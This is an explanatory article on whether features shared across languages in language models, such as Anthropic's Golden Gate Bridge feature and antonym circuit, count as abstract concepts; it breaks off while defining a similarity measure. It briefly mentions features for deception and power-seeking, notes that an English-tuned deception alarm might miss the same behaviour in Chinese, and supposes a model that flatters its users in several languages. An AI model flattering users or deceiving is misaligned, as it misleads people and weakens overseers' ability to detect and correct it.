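# Language-agnostic features as evidence of abstract concepts in language models

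## Shared features and the claim built on them

Language-agnostic features are parts of a language model's internal activity that respond to the same content in several languages. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and large ones learn from text in dozens of languages. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, have found features that become more active when a text mentions a particular bridge, for example, whether the text is in English, Greek or Vietnamese. Some of them take such features as evidence that models represent concepts, such as smallness or that particular bridge, independently of the words any language uses for them.

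The best-known statement of this view comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It rests mainly on two results, one from May 2024 and one from March 2025.

### From text to features

Consider one unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese:

- The opposite of "small" is "
- Le contraire de "petit" est "
- "小"的反义词是"

Anyone who reads the three languages will continue with "big", "grand" and "大", and so will a competent language model. The question is whether the model uses the same internal process for all three languages or a separate one for each.

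Before the model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (whole words, fragments of words or single characters) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A short common word is usually one token, while "contraire" may be two or three. Apart from punctuation, the three prompts share no tokens, so nothing in the input links "small" to "petit" or "小". If the model treats them alike, it learned to do so in training.

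Next the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, and a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B) updates it one after another. Every layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block, short for "multi-layer perceptron", works on each token's vector by itself, through thousands of simple units that researchers call neurons. The layer adds both outputs to what was there already, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, accordingly define the residual stream as a running sum:

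rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the vector after layer i, aᵢ is the output of the attention block, and mᵢ is the output of the MLP block. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, what an early layer writes stays available until a later layer cancels it.

The vector at the final quotation mark initially encodes little beyond the quotation mark itself. Attention then adds information the model has computed at "small", "petit" or "小" and at the word for "opposite", along with clues about the language of the text. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vectors for the three prompts must differ by then, since "big", "grand" and "大" are different tokens, but they could be similar in the middle layers. Earlier work reports such similarity. According to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026),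 the representations of sentences with the same meaning converge in the middle layers and then specialise toward the output language near the end, though they are only partly language-agnostic.

A feature is usually defined as a direction in the space of these vectors. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes a meaningful property by how far a vector extends along a particular direction. If there is a direction for smallness, the vectors at "small", "petit" and "小" would all extend along it, and each would also extend along another direction for its language. According to a related hypothesis, superposition, models represent more features than their vectors have entries by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another.

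Nobody knows these directions beforehand. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of looking for them. Researchers run the model on a great deal of text, record the vector x at one layer for each token, and train a small second network to take x apart and rebuild it. The first half of this network computes an activation for every candidate feature i:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The second half adds up the features' directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its activation, to get an approximation of x:

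x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts w, c, d and b to make this quantity as small as possible, on average over all the recorded vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the network could avoid the penalty by keeping its activations tiny and making up for them with very long direction vectors. There are far more candidate features than entries in x, but the penalty keeps nearly all of the features at zero on any one token.

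Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this recipe to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their three SAEs had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Newer variants reach the same sparsity by other means. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes one that zeroes every activation below a learned threshold and another that keeps only the k largest. This leaves some hundreds of features active out of ten thousand to a hundred thousand.

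Two properties of SAEs matter for any claim about languages. First, SAEs are trained without concept labels. A person or another language model names each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and the name can be wrong. Second, the dictionary of features depends on the training text and is incomplete. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English text mostly encode what is frequent in English, and capture correlations between languages weakly or not at all. A low count of shared features may therefore reflect the dictionary more than the model.

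### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For example, researchers could collect the activation vectors at the last quotation mark in a few hundred prompts, half asking for an opposite and half for a synonym, and fit a linear rule that tells the two groups apart. Success would show that the activations contain information about which was requested, but not that the model uses it.

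Ablation removes a feature, neuron or direction from the computation so that researchers can compare the output with and without it. The crudest form sets the activation to zero. Arora and colleagues use mean ablation, which sets the activation to its average over a dataset, keeping it closer to the values the model normally produces.

Steering changes what a model writes by adding a direction to its activations or holding a feature at a chosen value. It works in texts where the feature would normally be inactive, so it shows what the feature can cause, which may differ from what the feature normally does.

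Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, one can run the English prompt with "hot" in place of "small", record the activations at "hot", and insert them into the French prompt at "petit". If the model then answers "froid", it can use what it encoded about heat in English to answer in French. Researchers have since applied the same idea to prompts that ask for the translation of a word.

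### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues found a now-famous feature, one of millions in Claude 3 Sonnet, whose strongest activations are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. To check this, they asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well that name fitted about a thousand texts that activated the feature, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). The name fitted the texts with strong activations well. Weaker activations also occurred on similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks.

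That test concerns specificity, which is whether the bridge is really there when the feature is active. Sensitivity is the converse, whether the feature becomes active whenever the bridge comes up. The researchers said they had more trouble with sensitivity because it is hard to generate texts about a concept without bias. They used the multilingual evidence as what they called a basic check on it. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages and deleted any English in parentheses. In every example they printed (Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek), the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features.

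This is a striking result, but it comes from very few sentences. It is also less uniform than it looks. The Greek article spells out the sound of the English name in Greek letters, while the Russian one translates it, and a model might connect these two kinds of name to the English one in different ways. All the sentences were about the bridge, so the check could not show how the feature behaves on, for example, a Greek sentence about another bridge. The images may be stronger evidence. The SAE had learned only from text, yet the feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, which have no spelling or grammar.

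Steering the feature also changed what the model wrote. When Anthropic held it at ten times its normal maximum value, Claude 3 Sonnet brought up the bridge in answer to almost any query. Asked about its physical form, the model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", according to Anthropic's announcement.

The online commentary *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming features after the texts that activate them most gives a false sense of security, because most of the time when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues grant that specificity falls as activation weakens, but answer that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. Both points seem right. The objection is stronger when researchers compare languages by listing which features are active at all, because such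 a list counts weak, loosely related activations the same as strong ones.

### The antonym circuit

Anthropic noted at the time that finding a feature does not reveal how the model uses it, and ten months later its researchers tried to trace whole computations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the "opposite of small" prompt in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that replaces the MLP neurons of all layers at once, with 30 million features. In each language, features for smallness and oppositeness activated features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language of the prompt and turned largeness into the right word. Of the 27 features that the researchers took to be multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to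 appear in the simplified diagram for every language. The researchers then replaced one group of features at a time. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features that detect the language, the model still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language. The synonym swap took effect only at about four times the normal activation, which is unnaturally strong, but this threshold was similar in all three languages.

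Both results concern models released in 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet in March and Claude 3.5 Haiku in October, and the tools behind them have since lost some of their standing. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Decomposing models into components is no longer the main aim of Anthropic's own interpretability team, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

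However, the antonym result does not depend on the transcoder. Arora and colleagues ran 54 prompts about opposites, in nine languages, through Llama 3.1 8B and examined its ordinary neurons. One neuron in layer 14 separated the prompts about size from those about speed and temperature without error. The automatic description of another neuron mentions both German "kalter" and Spanish "fria", two words for "cold". There were more neurons associated with a particular output language than neurons like these two.

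### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic's announcement makes a stronger claim than the research paper. Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use "genuinely multilingual features, especially in the middle layers", but that English keeps a privileged position as the default output. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the announcement Anthropic published the same day for general readers, says that "Claude sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages". The post says this suggests a kind of universal "language of thought", a phrase from the philosophy of mind for an inner medium of thinking that is not English or any other spoken language. It also describes a shared abstract space where meanings exist and thinking can happen before translation into a specific language.

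As further support, the post reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does, so sharing appears to grow with scale. The post also suggests that, in practice, Claude may be able to learn something in one language and apply it in another.

The word "sometimes" is an important qualification in Anthropic's sentence. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their case studies as existence proofs and as a biased sample, because they could present only the cases in which their tools succeeded. The evidence therefore supports the claim that shared processing occurs in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is a much weaker basis for estimating how often.

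Saying that a model "thinks" is a bigger claim than saying that it has features shared across languages. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes the concepts active in a system from the propositions it represents and the attitudes it takes to them. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A list of features common to three languages would not resolve that kind of ambiguity. The antonym experiments show somewhat more than a list would, because the swaps show an operation acting on a word and producing a result, but they show this only for a single relation between single adjectives.

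### Sharing, concepts and transfer

Anthropic's sentence also runs together several questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether different languages activate the same features, and how many. The Golden Gate Bridge and "small" examples establish that this happens, but not how much of a model's activity on a paragraph would recur on a translation of it, in which layers, or for which pairs of languages. They also don't establish how much overlap to expect by chance, since two unrelated paragraphs will activate some of the same features.

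Deciding whether a shared feature is a concept is harder, partly because people disagree about what a concept is. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the sceptical point that any system that predicts text well will contain internal variables that correlate with things in the world. Correlating with the bridge is therefore not enough to make a variable *about* the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz also look for a causal role, and think that the steering experiment demonstrates one. More mundane explanations also have to be excluded. A feature that is active on all three versions of the sentence about "small" might respond to smallness or to any question about vocabulary. Comparing translations cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a faithful translation preserves both.

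The last, practical question is whether a finding made inside a model in one language holds in another. Templeton and colleagues reported features related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content. An engineer might find such a feature in English text and use it to raise an alarm. The alarm would work in Chinese only if the feature also responded to the same thing there, and strongly enough. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* states the expectation that follows from the optimistic view, that if features track meaning across languages and scripts, the names researchers give them should hold across both too.

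This does not follow from answers to the other questions. A feature could represent deception in both English and Chinese but activate more weakly in Chinese, so that a threshold tuned on English texts would miss it. Conversely, a probe fitted on English might work well on French because the two languages share many written words. Such a probe could then fail on Chinese, and these results would reveal little about concepts.

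## Deciding what would count as an abstract concept

Whether a feature shared across languages is a concept depends on what a concept must do, and people who study minds and models set very different standards. Under a modest standard, a feature counts as the concept of smallness, for example, if it responds to smallness however a text expresses it. A demanding standard also requires the model to be able to reason about smallness, and to be wrong about it, as people can. Comparing translations provides evidence about whether a feature meets the modest standard, but hardly any about the demanding one.

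Researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a model and for the property of the text that it responds to. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend two terms from philosophy to distinguish these. The vehicle is the internal item, such as a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can observe that text in two languages activates the same vehicle, but they have to argue for any claim about its content.

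A text also has a surface form, which is the words, script and grammar that express its content. "Small", "petit" and "小" differ in surface form but all express smallness. If a feature common to all three is an abstract concept, it represents smallness rather than a property of the words.

### Five claims of increasing strength

Anyone who says that a feature is a model's concept of smallness is making at least five claims. For each claim, the table gives an observation that would support it and what researchers learn about it from parallel sentences alone (sentences in different languages that are translations of each other).

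| Claim | Observation that would support it | What parallel sentences alone show |
|---|---|---|
| Response: the feature is active on translations of the same content | Activity on parallel sentences, well above the rate for unrelated ones | The claim itself, for the sentences in the test |
| Specificity: it is active only on that content | Little or no activity on sentences with the same topic and wording but different content | That the feature does not depend on one language's words |
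| Use: the model relies on it to produce its output | A change to the feature changes the output in the way its content predicts | Nothing |
| Inference: it supports the conclusions that the concept licenses | The same change also alters the model's answers about what follows | Nothing |
| Error: the model can apply it wrongly | The feature is active where the content is absent, and the model goes wrong accordingly | Nothing |

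Each claim depends on the ones above it, but researchers need not test them in that order. They often show that a model uses a feature before they know exactly what the feature responds to.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, find similar distinctions in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. On the loosest usage, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. A stricter usage requires that the information matter to the system's goals, or be in a format the rest of the system could read. The strictest requires that the system use the information. Baker and colleagues think each usage suits different research, so they don't consider the stricter ones more correct. A computer scientist who calls a layer's activity a "representation" and a philosopher who denies that it represents anything may therefore agree on all the facts.

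An internal state meaning "there is a cat" is more usable if it is the same whether the animal is seen, felt or heard, because later stages then need no separate machinery for each sense. A language-agnostic feature would likewise let later stages of a model work without separate machinery for each language, but only experiments on how the model uses the feature can show whether they do.

### What activity on translations establishes

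Philosophers and computer scientists often make the idea of carrying information precise with a quantity called mutual information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, does so as the first step in a definition of representation. For a feature R and a content z, it is

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the uncertainty about whether z is present in a text, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know whether the feature is active. Suppose that 10 texts out of 100 are about the Golden Gate Bridge, and z is that topic. H(z) is then 0.47 bits. A feature that is active on exactly those 10 texts removes all of this uncertainty. A feature that is active on those 10 and on 10 texts about other bridges leaves 0.20 bits, so it carries 0.27 bits of information about z.

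Both features carry information about the Golden Gate Bridge under Yetman's condition, which requires only an amount above zero. Both would be active on every translation of an article about the bridge, so a test on translations could not distinguish them. Information is also common in nature. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age, and argues that a system can have high mutual information with something without having any state that represents it.

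Baker and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an area of the human brain that responds to faces. Suppose it responds in the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. If we consider only the information its activity carries, the activity represents "face or outlet", and responding to an outlet is not a mistake. To say that it represents faces, we need something besides information, such as what the area is for.

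A feature that is active on "small", "petit" and "小" might represent smallness, size in general, or physical dimensions of any kind. Testing a fourth language would not settle which of these it represents. Narrowing it down requires contrasts, such as pairs of sentences that differ only in the size of the object.

A model could also have a concept without showing cross-language activity. For example, a model trained only on French text could have a concept of smallness that no comparison with English would reveal.

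### Features as unifiers

Beckmann and Queloz make the most developed case for treating features as something like concepts. They start from the idea, common in the theory of knowledge, that to understand something is to grasp connections, and they distinguish three levels at which a model can do this. Features belong to the level of conceptual understanding, which connects the different appearances of one thing. The other two levels are state-of-the-world understanding, which connects things into facts, and principled understanding, which connects many facts through a rule.

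On this account, a feature unifies many manifestations of one entity or property under a single representation. Beckmann and Queloz use the philosopher Ruth Millikan's term "same-tracking" for the ability to track something as the same thing across its different presentations. A text may refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or as the orange bridge in SF, in any of hundreds of languages. What comes next in the text depends on the bridge in every case, so a model can predict better if it connects all these descriptions to one internal representation.

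Beckmann and Queloz stress that a model learns a distinction only if doing so improves its predictions. Much of what follows "small" and "petit" depends on size, which favours a common representation. But the next word also has to be English in one case and French in the other, so training also favours distinguishing the languages.

If the purpose of a concept is to track the same thing across different presentations, then languages are among those presentations, and a feature shared across languages is direct evidence of a concept. This evidence is narrow, though. A feature that was active on the Golden Gate Bridge's name in six languages but not on "the orange bridge in San Francisco" would have linked only six names. Beckmann and Queloz mention a feature with a much wider range, which Tarng and colleagues found in 2025. It is active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the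 colon in the text face ":)", and on lines of code that draw eyes. Memorised word pairs are a poor explanation of this feature, because a colon is not a translation of "eye".

Same-tracking also requires excluding other things. A feature that lumped the Golden Gate Bridge together with the Brooklyn Bridge would track neither. Beckmann and Queloz accept this, and also that a feature both broad and specific could still be a mere correlate. They therefore add two conditions from recent philosophy: the feature must play a causal role in what the model does, and the model must exploit it.

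### What it takes for a model to use a feature

Yetman's definition spells out the causal condition. An internal state R of a system represents z if four things hold:

- R carries information about z.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z.
- R plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

The word "exploit" excludes causal effects unrelated to the information. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto is not using what the map shows about the streets. "Robust" means that the behaviour survives small changes in circumstances. A model that gave the opposite of "small" for one wording of the question but failed on another would not qualify.

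Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides exploitation into two questions. The first is whether later processing is sensitive to the internal state. Neurons might differ in colour, and their shades might by chance mirror some pattern in the outside world, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. The second is whether the system succeeds at its tasks because the state matches what it supposedly represents. Distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the neural distances, their match with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

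Williams gives an example of the right kind of evidence about sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when language models are asked for the capital of Poland, they add a particular vector in certain layers, which turns an internal state that would produce "Poland" into one that produces "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the models were processing other countries, it favoured "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but where it worked, it produced the right capital.

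The steering experiment on the Golden Gate Bridge feature looks weaker by this standard. Beckmann and Queloz conclude from it that the feature is "a causal lever that the system actively exploits". The experiment shows that later processing is sensitive to the feature. But a model that claims to be a bridge is failing at its task, so its answer cannot show that the feature normally helps it succeed. Evidence of that could come from removing the feature and finding that the model answers ordinary questions about the bridge less well. The antonym experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku come closer, because after the researchers put in features for heat, the model gave the correct opposite of "hot".

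Even a model that passes these tests may be representing something other than the concept. Yetman describes an imaginary English–French translator that stores the letter pairs in "kitten" and associates them with "chaton". Given the new word "kitty", it finds that most of the letter pairs match and answers "chaton" again. Some critics say that language models do no more than this kind of approximate look-up. Yetman replies that approximate look-up already involves representations, since the system compares the input with stored features. That seems right, but the translator represents spelling. It would show this by translating "mitten" as "chaton" too, if that word were also new to it. Yetman takes no position on whether a model's representations are concepts or whether they concern the world or only text. Beckmann and Queloz draw a stronger conclusion from these conditions than Yetman does.

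### Drawing inferences

People who have the concept of smallness know that a small thing is not large, and that a small elephant is bigger than a large mouse. According to inferentialist or conceptual-role theories, having a concept consists largely in being able to make such inferences. Chalmers notes that theories based on information do well with perception but less well with addition or democracy, which theories based on use handle better, though they often leave the content indeterminate. Many philosophers now combine the two. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Piantadosi and Hill apply the conceptual-role view to language models. They point out that nobody directly perceives justice, a prime number or a quark, and that a model can learn from text how such concepts relate to one another.

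Researchers can test for inference by altering what a model represents and checking whether its behavior changes accordingly. Chalmers discusses a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. When researchers altered the network's internal activity to represent a white tile on one square instead of a black one, it produced moves that suited the altered board, combining the new information with the rest of the position.

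Tests on facts about the world gave a more mixed result. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, an open model from 2021, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would hope. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers adds that the method seems sensitive to words rather than concepts, since it treats "Cheese" and "Fromage" separately.

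This last observation shows why researchers cannot assume that everything a model associates with a feature in English is also available in French. It does not refute the claim about shared concepts, because the separation may come from the editing method, and a model could have one representation of cheese with a separate route to it from each word.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why asking what a word means is a better test of understanding for people than for language models. It treats a concept as a set of rules for classifying things, such as the rules for what makes a poem a haiku. If someone defines "haiku" accurately, we trust them to recognise one, because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, and a good definition rules most of these out. A model might misunderstand in ways that no person does, so it could define "small"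 perfectly in three languages and still apply it badly in all three.

The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (January 2026) raises the same problem for a larger set of tests. Scientists have devised ways to find out what infants, animals and patients with brain injuries understand, and these methods are natural tools for studying AI. But the talk suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns point to something essential in what we mean by "concept".

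One can reply that a model may fail in unfamiliar ways and still have concepts. Chalmers makes a similar reply about belief, and rejects definitions so tied to human psychology that Martians could not have beliefs. This reply leaves open the possibility that models have concepts, but gives no reason to think they do. The talk's practical lesson still holds that a few correct answers are weaker evidence about a model than about a child, so researchers have to test the inferences one by one, and in each language.

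### Applying a concept wrongly

Many philosophers hold that a concept must have correct and incorrect applications. Something can carry information without meeting this requirement. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The person's visual system carries as much information as before, yet they reach to the left for an object on the right. We want to say that they misrepresent where the object is, but that requires a standard of correctness that the information does not supply.

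Beckmann and Queloz consider two possible standards. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can assess a system's uses of a concept, as they do with language models. Others look to a state's function, which is what it was selected to do. Williams explains this with a frog that snaps at small black things flying past. Frogs kept this habit because most of those things were flies, so a frog that catches a pellet has made a mistake. Training also selects, because it strengthens whatever lowers a model's error, so on this view a feature can acquire a function and can then be used wrongly.

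Whether an answer is wrong then depends on what the training rewarded. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków while most people go on writing "Warsaw". Answering "Warsaw" would be right for a model trained only to predict text, but wrong for one trained to give true answers. Whether training can connect a model's states to the world in this way is also disputed. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that it can for some models, especially those fine-tuned on human feedback.

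Beckmann and Queloz also say that Claude's description of itself as the Golden Gate Bridge evokes the distinction between correct and incorrect use. This is weak evidence, because the researchers forced the error on the model. Errors that the model makes without intervention would be more informative, and words that look alike in two languages are a good place to look for them. For example, "Gift" is German for "poison". Suppose that a feature for presents became active when the model read "Gift" on a German warning label, and the model went on to write about wrapping paper. The feature would be active even though the label did not mention a present, and the model would have made the mistake we would expect if the feature represented presents.

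Harding proposed in 2023 that a representation must be capable of misrepresenting, but Yetman doubts that this condition is necessary. A map that is accurate only about highways will serve a driver who keeps to them, and a fully accurate map held the wrong way round will lead a driver astray, so accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. This argument is persuasive about representation in general. It is less clear that it applies to concepts, because someone who could not be wrong about which things are small would hardly be classifying things as small.

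### Shared features that are not concepts

Chalmers's main caution is that features come in many kinds. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that is active when the model is being sycophantic. One can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, and Chalmers thinks sycophancy looks more like a behavioural disposition or character trait than a concept. Other features may correspond to whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or to attitudes, such as uncertainty.

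A language-agnostic feature could still be a disposition rather than a concept. Suppose a model flatters its users in English, Greek and Vietnamese, and the same feature is active each time. The feature might also be specific to flattery, and removing it might make the model more candid. It would then satisfy the claims about response, specificity and use while being only a disposition to flatter. A better test would be to give the model a story about a courtier who flatters a king. A feature that represents the concept of flattery should be active when the model reads the story, even if the model is not flattering anyone.

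Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, shows how varied features are. In one example, four features of a small one-layer model contribute noticeably at the word "growing" in the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, where Ishmael describes "growing grim" about the mouth. The strongest responds to forms of the English verb "grow". The others respond to words ending in "-ing", to verbs about the speaker and the passage of time, and to verbs about parts of the body. Grindrod also lists 25 random features from Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Some sound like concepts, such as those for salt and roofs. Others respond to the keyword "namespace" in computer code or the format of legal citations.

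Chalmers calls the results from Claude 3 Sonnet an impressive potential display of concepts, but he suggests "feature" as the neutral word for everything found, whether or not it is a concept. The distinction matters most when counting features. If 30% of a model's active features recur in a translation, some of them will concern quotation marks, the genre of the text or the model's own behaviour.

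### Whether a concept exists apart from its relations

Grindrod defends holism, the view that expressions get their meaning from their relations to other expressions. Talk of "the smallness feature" suggests instead that a concept is an item a model either has or lacks. Language models represent words as points in a space, with words of similar meaning close together. The axes have no fixed significance. Two models capture the meaning of "king" in the same way to the extent that "king" has the same nearest neighbours in both.

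SAE features seem to support a rival view, because an SAE rebuilds a model's activations by adding features together. On this view, "king" might be the sum of features for being male, royal and a leader, much as some linguists once hoped to define every word from a stock of basic meanings.

Grindrod answers that something can be rebuilt from a set of parts without those parts being parts of its meaning. Suppose we printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be duplicates, and we could rebuild many words from a common stock, but we would learn nothing about meaning from the strips.

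The analogy is less convincing for language-agnostic features. A strip that "small" shares with "smell" reflects how English is printed, and we wouldn't expect it to recur in "小". A feature that is active on both "small" and "小" has at least picked out something that isn't typographical. Grindrod grants that the interpretability of features is some evidence for the rival picture, and activity across scripts adds to that evidence. But activity across scripts doesn't show that the features are basic, and Grindrod has two further arguments against their being basic.

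One objection comes from Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who gave up the idea of basic meanings after helping to develop it. If "red" consists of "coloured" plus something else, that other part ought to be a possible meaning by itself. But anything that separates red from the other colours already specifies a colour, so "coloured" adds nothing. The problem is worse for features because they come in degrees, and it is hard to say what "king" would mean with the royal feature at half strength.

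Grindrod also argues that larger SAEs may move away from basic meanings. If a small SAE has separate features for blue, red, green, circle and square, a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can lower its penalty by learning "blue square" as a single feature. Similarly, it might learn "smallness in French" and "smallness in English" as separate features. The shared component, smallness, would still be in the model's activations, but it would no longer have its own feature.

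Other results also suggest that no single list of features should be treated as final. According to *From Found to Designed* (2026), only a fraction of SAE features consistently recur when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe organisms at the level of cells, organs or ecosystems, depending on their purpose. If networks can also be described at several levels, the number of features that two languages share has no single correct value, although each list can still support useful predictions.

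Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units just as words are, with their own places in the network of similarities. An old objection to holism is that no two people make exactly the same connections between words, so if meaning depends on all the connections, no two people mean the same thing. Drawing on earlier work with Porter and Hansen, Grindrod answers that meanings can be more or less similar, depending on how much their neighbours overlap.

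That answer suits translation well. French speakers call a younger brother "petit frère", but English speakers usually say "little brother" rather than "small brother". "Small" and "petit" share many neighbours but not all, so it seems reasonable to say that they share a concept to a degree. If so, finding one feature that is active on both words doesn't establish that the concept is the same. Researchers would also have to compare how that feature relates to other features in each language. Two languages could also have the same pattern of relations along entirely different directions, and so share concepts without sharing any features.

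A sceptic can accept that a feature is active in several languages and still attribute this to shared tokens and script, a shared topic, artefacts of the SAE, memorised translation pairs, text statistics, or the model routing other languages through English.

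## Measuring how much two languages share

Researchers need to know how much two languages share before they can weigh the sceptic's alternatives, but no single number captures this. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. That comparison depends on which features count as active, in which layers, and on how much text. Different choices can produce a high or low figure from the same activations.

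### What to compare, and where

A researcher has to choose what to compare. Neurons have the advantage of being defined by the model itself. SAE features are often easier to interpret, but they come from a second network, and another SAE would produce different ones. A single direction, such as one a probe has learned, lets the researcher test one property at a time. Comparing whole activation vectors leaves nothing out, but the similarity score doesn't show which content produced it.

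Measured similarity also depends on the layer. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared English with Polish in the open model OLMo-3-7B and found the greatest similarity in the middle layers (*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*). Someone who measured only the last layer would conclude that the two languages are less similar.

Even in a model's middle layers, the residual stream contains much of the information that early layers added about the specific words. Doshi and colleagues remove some of this by predicting each layer's vectors from the previous layer's with a linear formula and keeping only the remainder. They compared English with Polish and English with Romanian in two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. In most layers, the remainders were more similar across languages than the raw vectors were.

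Translations also differ in length and word order, so researchers can't just compare the third token of one sentence with the third token of the other. They can average the vectors over each sentence, use the vector of the last token (which has received information from all the others), or use software that pairs up corresponding words. Averages are convenient, but they mostly reflect the overall meaning of a sentence, and they could be similar in two languages even if the vectors for individual words are quite different.

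### Counting shared features

For units that are either active or inactive, the usual measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features two texts both activate, divided by the number that either activates. If A and B are the two sets of active features,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose an English sentence and its French translation each activate 20 features, and 11 of them are shared. The two sentences activate 20 + 20 − 11 = 29 different features between them, so the Jaccard similarity is 11/29, or about 0.38. This is below one half, even though each sentence shares more than half of its features with the other, because the denominator counts the unshared features of both sentences.

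If the researcher raises the threshold for calling a feature active, so that only the ten strongest in each sentence count, the similarity could rise or fall from the original 11 out of 20. It rises to 8/12, or 0.67, if the sentences share eight of their ten features, and falls to 3/17, or 0.18, if they share only three.

No threshold is right for every purpose, since a low one favours sensitivity and a high one favours specificity.

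Some SAEs keep only the k highest-scoring features on each token, which complicates the measurement. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a feature with a positive score can then be dropped because other features score higher. In a Chinese sentence, features specific to Chinese could displace a shared feature even if it scored as high as it did in English.

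The similarity also depends on the size of the sets. If a wordy English sentence activates 40 features and a terse translation activates 20, the similarity can't exceed 20/40, even if every feature of the translation recurs in the original. Large sets also overlap more by chance. Two random sets that each contain a fraction p of the dictionary have an expected similarity of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.05 if each text activates a tenth of the dictionary and 0.33 if each activates half. Features pooled over a page will therefore overlap more than features from a single token, whatever the page is about.

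### Comparing distances and neighbours

Whole activation vectors need a different kind of measure, and the most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Take n sentences and their translations. For each language, subtract the average vector, then fill in an n-by-n table with the dot product of every pair of sentences, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. CKA measures how well the English table K matches the French table L:

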